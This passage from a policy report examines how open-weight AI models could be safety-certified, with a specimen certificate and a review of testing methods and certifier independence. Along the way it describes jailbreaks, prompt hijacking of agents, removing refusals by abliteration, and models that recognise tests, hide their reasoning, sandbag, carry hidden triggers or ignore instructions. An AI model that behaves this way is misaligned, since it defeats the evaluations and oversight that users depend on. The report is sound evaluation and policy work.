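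A plain statement of results takes longer to read but lets users apply their own standards. A bank, for example, might want a higher refusal rate than a novelist. A certificate should probably give the results for each claim, with a pass or fail beside them wherever the certifier can justify a threshold. The hub could then build a shorter label from the certificate without losing the details.

### Certifying a model or a hosted application

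A model page like GLM-5.3's offers both downloadable files and links to company-hosted copies. A single badge could seem to cover both, although they need different certificates.

With a hosted application, the certifier can test the whole service, including its filters, the operator's instructions to the model and any tools the model can use. Visitors cannot simply switch the filters off, so good refusals are much stronger evidence here than for downloaded weights.

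The operator of a service can change it at any time, so a certifier would have to repeat the tests regularly or require the operator to report changes. A certificate for a model can refer to exact files, because the weights of a particular version stay the same.

Neither certificate can replace the other. A Space might pass because its filter blocks harmful answers that the model would otherwise give. Conversely, a model that behaves well in a chat may do worse as an agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots.

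### A specimen for Heron-8B

The specimen below combines several claims. All the details are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron-8B version 1.2, original files only. The attached digests identify the files. |
| Files | Two scanners that support the file format found no malicious code. The files match the developer's signed originals. |
| Documentation | The developer's records support its published test scores. The certifier did not examine the training data. |
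| Behaviour as shipped | **Criteria:** refuse at least 90% of harmful requests in each category and answer at least 90% of harmless ones. **Results:** refused 460 of 500 requests about fraud (92%) and 282 of 300 about malware (94%); answered 465 of 500 harmless requests (93%). **Passed.** |
| Behaviour after modification | No claim. After the certifier removed the safeguards, the model refused 15 of the 500 fraud requests (3%). |
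| Severe harm: attacks on company networks | **Criterion:** complete none of 20 test attacks with safeguards removed. **Result:** completed none. **Passed.** |
| Exclusions | Languages other than English, refusals when the model works as an agent, hosted applications, all derivatives (including compressed copies), and any harm not named above. |
| Dates | Issued 1 December 2026. Expires 1 June 2027. |

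The certificate needs an expiry date even though the files will not change, because people may find new ways to get harmful help from the model. If a new version has a material change, such as new training data or a different design, Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whatever the change affects.

A badge saying "certified safe" would omit most of this information. A Spanish company might use Heron-8B for its customers without realising that the certifier had tested it only in English. Even an English-speaking user would not learn that the model had answered 40 of the 500 fraud requests.

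The badge could also mislead the hub's own staff. They might assume that Heron-8B was of little use to fraudsters, although the certifier had found that the model without its safeguards refused only 3% of fraud requests. With the specimen, they could see that result and decide whether a version with the safeguards removed should stay on the hub.

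## Testing an open-weight model

The figures in the Heron-8B specimen, such as 460 refusals out of 500, would come from several stages of work. The certifier fixes the exact version and settings, runs standard harm tests and has people attack the model. It then modifies a copy and tests it again, brings in specialists for the most severe risks, and reports the results with their uncertainty. Outside testers published results for several open-weight models in 2026. Their tests weren't part of a certification scheme, but they give a good idea of the work and some of its costs.

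### Fixing the version and settings

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, documents this stage unusually well in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It avoided all hosted services, including Z.ai's, because hosted copies can give different results, especially in tests of safeguards.

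CAISI then chose to test a compressed version of the weights, with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had weakened the model, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and reproduced the scores.

Small choices in how a model is tested can change its score. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores fell by 5–10%. When a model works as an agent, the tester also has to set a limit on how much it can do. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task in one hacking test and up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) in another. A model that fails within 300 messages might succeed with 3,000, so a certificate should state the limit alongside the score.

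The computing power needed to test a model depends mostly on the model's size. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 processors, which are made for data centres. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 320 gigabytes, so a tester would need at least three H200s, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, just to load the model. The imaginary Heron-8B would fit easily on one.

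Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Interest in a new open model usually lasts six weeks, so about half of that period had already passed. CAISI did not test modified versions of the model.

### Standard harm benchmarks

A certifier can start with a fixed set of harmful requests, which makes results comparable between models. The best-known general set is AILuminate from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its first full version, from December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret. A group of AI models judges the answers, and the tested model receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". The top grade requires at least 99.9% acceptable answers, while the lower grades depend on a comparison with reference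 models. In October 2025 MLCommons added a trial version (0.5) of a test that uses jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

AILuminate grades a model as shipped. A good grade could support the behaviour claim in Heron-8B's certificate, but not a claim about modified copies.

CAISI uses its own unpublished questions. Its cybersecurity set has 30 clearly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, since a model can respond to a request without giving any useful information. On sensitive questions about biology, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models in the comparison.

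The same model behaved very differently as an agent. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). GLM-5.2 never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, which may explain the difference. A certifier who tested only chat requests would have missed this and reported good safeguards against hacking.

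### Plain requests to image tools

For some models, one ordinary request is enough to find a serious problem. AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, ran the test in which seven of nine image-editing models undressed a woman (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). It chose the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on 25 June 2026, gave each one an AI-generated picture and asked for the same person "topless". It did not try to get round any safeguards.

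A single success proves that a model can do this, but the two refusals prove little because those models might have complied with different wording. The test also doesn't show what share of the hub's models can do this, because the researchers deliberately picked prominent ones. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 40% to 97%.

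Bouchaud and Semenzin also examined whether the people who build Spaces add their own filters. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The language model may have misread some of the code, and this method would miss a filter that runs outside the Space, but the true share would still be low unless there were a great many such errors.

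The researchers put their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face for a week to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of the 1,081 distinct requests, which came in 33 languages, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

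The researchers stored no account details, so they could not tell how many people sent these requests. One user who kept rewording a failed request could have sent dozens. But the experiment gives certifiers a sample of what users actually type, which most benchmarks lack.

In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that tests Spaces automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that nudity alone is not enough to identify non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), since people also make sexual images legitimately. The prototype therefore checks the output for both sexual content and a face that matches the one in the original picture. Free software exists for both checks.

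The prototype can test many Spaces because 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that usually lets other programs send requests. It found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures. It can miss sexualised pictures in which the person stays dressed, and it can't detect a celebrity's face when the user supplies no picture. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates. Before a hub removed anything based on this test, someone would have to measure how often it flags harmless Spaces and misses harmful ones.

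### What 1,000 clean answers prove

Suppose a certifier sends Heron-8B 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails independently on each request with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The certifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%.

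A failure rate of 0.3% would allow 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. When a model passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate. A perfect score on CAISI's set of 30 questions would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. A certifier would need about 3 million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

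The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests users will send. A thousand variations on twenty basic questions give much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. If all the test requests are in English, the 0.3% does not apply to users who write in any of the other 32 languages that AI Forensics recorded.

The limit does not hold against someone who searches for a prompt that works. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand disguised requests has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests without a failure. But an attacker who tries 3,000 different disguises has a 95% chance of at least one success, and on the attacker's own computer nobody counts the attempts or closes the account. The attacker can then reuse the successful prompt and post it online, and the failure rate may be close to 100% for everyone who copies it.

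### Having people attack the model

The certifier therefore has to search for bad prompts too. The easiest way is to try jailbreaks that are already public. CAISI tried 30 of them on each model and reported the most effective. GLM-5.2 resisted them fairly well, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

Public attacks are only a starting point for testing, because a developer can train a model to resist them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an agent reading it will follow them. None of the 31 public attacks worked. CAISI then ran a harder test, using an automated system that invents attacks and improves them for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

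GLM-5.3 did much worse in a test of its safeguards against cyber misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so this comparison is not independent. A certifier with no stake in either company should repeat the test.

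The result of an attack also depends on how long the attackers had, so a statement that a model "resisted expert attack" means little without the number of hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", which works on many kinds of harmful request. That time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, but every system the institute tested remained vulnerable.

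For an open-weight model, the certificate should also state whether the testers used the weights in their attacks. Anyone with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a refusal less likely, instead of guessing. Real attackers will have this advantage, so the testers need it too.

### Testing a modified copy

CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and warned that its results measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. The next stage is to change a copy of the model and repeat the tests.

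The certifier can try to remove the model's refusals with the method used to make "abliterated" models. According to Stokel-Walker, Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer. A free program called Heretic now lets anyone remove refusals. The certifier should also train one copy of the model on harmful examples, and another on harmless material to check whether this accidentally weakens its safeguards.

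Each modified copy needs to be tested for both refusals and capabilities, because the change may damage the model's abilities too. A copy that answers every question about malware but writes code that doesn't run is less dangerous than its refusal rate suggests. Anthropic counted GLM-5.3's refusals with the safeguards removed and separately tested whether the model could build working exploits for known browser flaws. The model succeeded in 12% of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker.

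Removing the safeguards is cheap, so most of the cost comes from rerunning the full set of tests on every copy. A certifier with a small budget could start with the abliterated copy, because that version is the most likely to appear on the hub within days.

Some models have hardly any safeguards to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking abilities of a Chinese open-weight model in December 2026. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did not refuse any of the tasks.

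### Specialists for severe risks

General testers can count refusals, but they often can't judge whether an answer would help someone cause a disaster. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A biologist has to decide whether the instructions would work and whether they add anything to what a textbook explains.

Hacking is easier to test, because specialists can let the model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular did this with the official version of GLM-5.3. Irregular's scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to plan several steps, move between machines and recover from mistakes. UK AISI used simulated company networks to test Kimi K3.1 Pro. Martin (2026)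 reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

Government testers UK AISI and CAISI also worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public test in which a model receives a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Shen (2026) reports the comparison with US models in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI had already used ExploitBench to test GLM-5.2 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

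| Model and tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | ExploitBench | 21.4%, against 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI | ExploitBench | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models |
| GLM-5.3, Irregular | 13 attacks with several stages | Completed 3 at least once; refused none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, UK AISI | New simulated networks | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on three; did not complete the hardest |

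The results show why a certificate for severe harm needs an early expiry date. In July, Kimi K3 was far behind the best US models. Its successor, whose weights came out in November, matched a model Anthropic had released in June. Because the tests differ, the results do not form a single ranking.

These tests can themselves cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of the work around the start of October. A certifier that can't take similar precautions should leave these tests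 to someone who can.

Specialists also need access before release if their findings are to affect the release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI took 22 days for GLM-5.2, which suggests that two weeks is tight for an outside body.

### Tests that the law restricts

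A tester can't simply ask an image model for child sexual abuse imagery to see whether it complies. In the UK, making such an image is a crime, including with AI, and there is no general exception for safety testing, so the tester would commit an offence if the model produced one.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a way round this problem in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers could designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. These testers could then check, under strict conditions, whether a model can produce such images. The government also wanted them to check for safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

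Under the proposal, ministers would first have to set the rules and choose which testers to authorise, so a certifier should treat these tests as forbidden unless it has its own authorisation. UK authorisation would also not protect a tester from the law in another country.

Certifiers without permission have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes, since a model that does both may be able to combine them. They can also look for signs of illegal training images without generating any pictures. Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, propose doing this by examining the model's parameters and the early stages of image generation, among other things. They call the approach promising but leave controlled experiments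 to future work, so a certificate should not rely on it yet.

### Leaked questions

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. It could compare the altered program with the original from memory, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Cutting off its internet access would not have prevented this. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to write out remembered code, but it repeatedly did.

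Unpublished test questions are a better guide than published ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Leaked answers may not explain the whole difference, since the tests also measure different skills.

Leaked test requests can make a dangerous model look cautious. A developer could train Heron-8B to refuse the exact fraud requests in a public benchmark while it still answers new ones. The certifier can check for this by rewriting the requests. If Heron-8B refuses 92% of the published versions but only 70% of the rewritten ones, the lower figure is closer to the refusal rate users will see.

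Open weights let the certifier keep its test questions secret from the developer. It can download the weights and run the whole test on its own machines, whereas testing a hosted model requires sending the questions to the developer's servers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better when it recognises a test. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the same work, adds that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them.

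Testers often check a model's written reasoning before it answers for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models in the comparison was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. A model could therefore notice a test without mentioning it.

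The figures come from two closed models, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI did not measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Open-weight models may be easier to read for now. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability. If the gap is as small in other respects, certifiers will soon face the same problem.

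A certifier can make a test harder for the model to recognize by using realistic material, such as real user requests with personal details removed. It can also run the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If Heron-8B refuses 95% of fraud requests in the artificial setting and 75% in the realistic one, the certifier should report both figures and compare the lower one with the pass mark.

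Models may also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call "sandbagging". This matters most for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a low score supports that claim. UK AISI has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. With open weights, a certifier can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score suddenly jumps.

### Hidden triggers

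Hidden behaviour that someone planted during training is even harder to find, because the model may seem normal until it receives the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of five words, each from a list of 10,000 common ones. There are 10²⁰ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 3 million years to try them all.

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which gives more people a chance to add a trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Neither point is evidence that a particular model has a trigger, and a certifier should apply the same checks wherever a model comes from.

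The certifier can try likely triggers, such as dates, company names and strange strings of characters. It can also ask for the training data and search it for suspicious documents. Neither method justifies promising that the model has no hidden behaviour, so the certificate should list the searches the certifier made and state that it does not cover triggers the certifier did not look for.

### Reporting the results

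Evaluators should report a range with every score. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking puzzles CAISI gave it. The standard error, which measures how much a score would vary by chance, is √(0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285), or about 2.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 34% to 45%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% on the same puzzles, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The 9.1-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error of about 4.2 points, so it is probably not due to chance, though a 4-point gap could easily have been.

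Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. Many of CAISI's charts for GLM-5.2 show the standard error, while the joint chart for Kimi K3 shows 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as long for the same data. A reader who compared the charts without reading the captions could think the GLM-5.2 results were far more precise.

Error bars do not account for mistakes by the grader, which is often another AI model. When UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, it checked the monitor against examples people had found by hand. Because the monitor might still miss some cases, UK AISI treated the monitor's counts as minimums. A certifier should check its grader in the same way and publish the error rate.

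Whether Heron-8B passes could depend on how many harmful answers the grader missed. If the grader missed one in ten, the true number would be about 44 instead of 40, and the refusal rate would be about 91%, still above the 90% threshold. If it missed one in four, the true number would be about 53, and Heron-8B would fail.

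## Choosing certifiers and keeping them independent

A certifier makes many choices that can turn a fail into a pass, such as how long to attack the model and how carefully to check the grader. A developer who picks and pays the certifier has a reason to look for a lenient one. Hubs could use any of four arrangements to decide whose certificates to accept.

| Arrangement | Who would probably pay | Main problem with incentives |
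|---|---|---|
| The hub picks its certifiers | The hub, perhaps through a fee on developers | Certifiers need the hub's goodwill, and the hub wants popular models on its site |
| A standards body accredits certifiers | Developers pay certifiers, which pay for their accreditation | Developers can choose the most lenient accredited certifier |
| A government designates certifiers | Developers, with public money for oversight | Developers can choose the most lenient designated certifier |
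| Anyone may publish a certificate | Developers, donors, customers or competitors | Users have to work out who paid and whom to trust |

Hugging Face already picks the companies that scan its files, and it could pick certifiers the same way. This would be quick to set up and would let the hub drop a bad certifier at once, but the hub could also drop a certifier for being strict.

Many testing laboratories hold accreditation from national bodies, which check their staff, equipment and methods against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. There are no agreed tests that AI certifiers could be accredited to perform. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has made a start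 with a standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

If anyone may publish a certificate, certifiers can assess a model without the developer's permission. AI Forensics tested image tools that no developer had submitted, and Anthropic tested a competitor's model. But the owner of a pseudonymous account could also certify their own uploads under another name. A hub could reasonably show any outsider's findings as evidence but count only certificates from accredited or designated certifiers towards a requirement.

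Under any arrangement, there would be few certifiers to choose from at first. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI.

### What happened to website trust seals

Websites have already tried certification that applicants pay for. From the late 1990s, companies such as TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than other sites.

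A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. To judge trustworthiness, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. Its software gave a new email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

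| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. BBBOnLine's better result could be due to chance, since it is based on three sites.

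TRUSTe's members also seem to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. But Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain. One explanation is that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which made it valuable to dubious sites.

TRUSTe rarely punished its members. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. In an earlier post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman pointed out that tough rules are unlikely when a certifier earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection.

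TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study came out, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before being certified. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to TRUSTe, whose seal covered privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send. An address that Edelman's study traced to one certified site received 485 emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users read the seals as a general sign of good practice.

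Payment by applicants can't be the whole explanation, because BBBOnLine charged them too, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what they reported about themselves. But BBBOnLine was slow, with only 631 certificates issued when Edelman wrote, and it later closed to new applicants.

The study shows that a lenient seal can end up disproportionately on the sites that least deserve it, which is reason enough for a hub to control who may certify. It doesn't show that weak sites compared the two schemes and chose the easier one.

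### California's designated certifiers

California has chosen to have the government designate auditors. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which provides for approved AI auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the law's text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs, which must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Companies, universities, non-profits and individuals can all qualify.

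The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements and the criteria for designation. It must consider at least whether an applicant:

- can assess a model's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is independent of the company it assesses, including in its management and conclusions.

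Applicants also have to name the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. An IVO therefore could not legally charge only successful applicants. Even so, Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may expect future work, or continued access to a company's models, to depend on favourable findings.

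By the same date, the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The procedures must cover failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate records and lapses in cybersecurity. They must also cover any conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question.

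The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating a model in California, but an audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit. The law does not mention model hubs, so an IVO's certificate would affect downloads from Hugging Face only if the hub chose to recognise it.

SB 813 also sets no safety standard for models. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped the commission and both standards before the bill passed. Two IVOs could therefore test Heron-8B with different questions and pass marks. Each IVO has to report every year on its methods and any relevant funding changes, but it doesn't have to report which models failed.

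Virginia has been more cautious. Its bill originally created a state licence for IVOs, according to VPAP (2026), a site that tracks Virginia politics. The version the governor signed in April 2026 only orders a study. The *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) require a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, including whether risk can be measured and what the framework would cost. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider licensing.

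Virginia's legislature set aside $25,000 for this work in its budget amendment *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The report was due by 1 November 2026 but does not appear to be public. The non-profit Fathom sponsored California's SB 813 and welcomed Virginia's law as a first step towards the same framework, so the two states' interest is not independent evidence of the idea's appeal.

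### How much an audit can establish

Even an independent certifier can only assess what it has seen. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. The levels measure the strength of the evidence, so an audit could reach a high level and still conclude that a company's safety practices are terrible.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
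|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, by sending it requests, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Parts of the models' internals, samples of logs and training data, internal records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
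| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

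Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from more demand for audits. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates.

The levels only partly fit open-weight models. To test a closed model at AAL-1, the auditor needs the company to provide access and switch off its filters. Anyone can download Heron-8B's weights, inspect them and retrain a copy, so access to the model itself is closer to AAL-3. The certifier can also publish a bad result without fear of losing access to the weights.

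Public weights reveal much less about the company. A certifier can't tell from them what the training data contained, whether the developer left out bad test results, or whether staff raised concerns before release. If Heron-8B's developer refused to cooperate, the certifier could still complete the parts of the certificate on files and behaviour, but would have to write "no claim" under documentation.

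Some of what an auditor would examine at a company that keeps its weights private matters less for open models. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once the developer has published them, and the developer can't monitor people who run the model themselves. The developer's decisions before release matter more because it can't recall the files afterwards. OpenAI gave outside reviewers drafts of its risk assessment for the open-weight model gpt-oss, including work on versions it had trained to be more dangerous. Other developers could also share drafts with reviewers without publishing them.

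Cost also limits how many models could get this kind of audit. About 44,000 models account for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face, and AAL-1 audits of all of them, at $300,000 each, would cost $13.2 billion. That is slightly more than the $12.93 billion Nvidia is paying for the whole platform, according to Tech.eu (2026). Auditing only the 200 most downloaded models would cost $60 million. Many of these are small and need only cheap automated tests, so a hub should reserve full audits for the few that could do serious harm.

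### Letting users pay for open-source checks

The developer of a free model may have no income to pay a certifier. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, offers a possible solution. Article 25 lets the European Commission set up voluntary security attestation programmes for free and open-source software. Developers, users and other third parties could use them to assess whether the software meets some or all of the Act's requirements.

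The programmes are meant to help manufacturers, who must check the open-source components they build into their products. According to the Act's introductory text, these manufacturers, other users or public authorities could start or finance an attestation. For example, a company that built Heron-8B into software for hospitals could pay for the check and share the result with the model's other users. It would also have reason to want an accurate result, since it would suffer if its product failed.

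The Commission must adopt further legislation before any programme can begin, and it does not appear to have done so. The Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

An attestation would also cover cybersecurity, not whether a model helps people commit fraud. It's unclear how many open-weight models would qualify, because the Act defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code and its licence. Letting users pay could still work for safety certificates outside the Act.

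### Making lenient certification harder

Hubs can reduce the advantage of choosing a lenient certifier by re-testing certified models at random. Suppose a certifier has issued 200 certificates, 20 of them undeserved. If another certifier re-tests 20 of the 200 models at random, it has about an 89% chance of picking at least one with an undeserved certificate. Open weights make this practical because the second certifier doesn't need the developer's help. Several failed re-tests would be a reason to examine the certifier's other work, though a single failure may be bad luck.

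Certifiers should also publish failures, because a developer can benefit from trying several certifiers even when all of them are strict. Suppose Heron-8B refuses 88% of fraud requests overall and the pass mark is 90%. It would still have about a 10% chance of passing a test of 500 random requests. If the developer went to five certifiers and each used its own random requests, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%. Users who saw only the pass would not know that other certifiers had failed the model.

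To prevent this, each certifier could publicly register a test before starting it and later publish the result, even if the developer withdraws. However, publishing a failure can advertise the model to people who want one without safeguards. The certifier could first give the developer a short time to fix the problem, and it should keep the prompts that caused the failure private.

Assigning certifiers by lot would stop developers from choosing their own. If one of ten certifiers is lenient and developers can choose, every developer of a weak model can go to that one. With a lottery, only about one in ten would get it. The lottery would have to include only certifiers with the right skills, because a specialist in chatbots may know little about image generators.

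A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

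The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how well a lottery would work alone. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a model's behaviour. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than an analogy with website seals, because the researchers compared randomly chosen groups.

The central fund may matter as much as the lottery. Brundage and colleagues list several possible funding sources, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a pool run by a regulator, but they don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and audit firms to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a potential threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. AI certifiers may find it hard to stay below that share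 while there are so few large developers.

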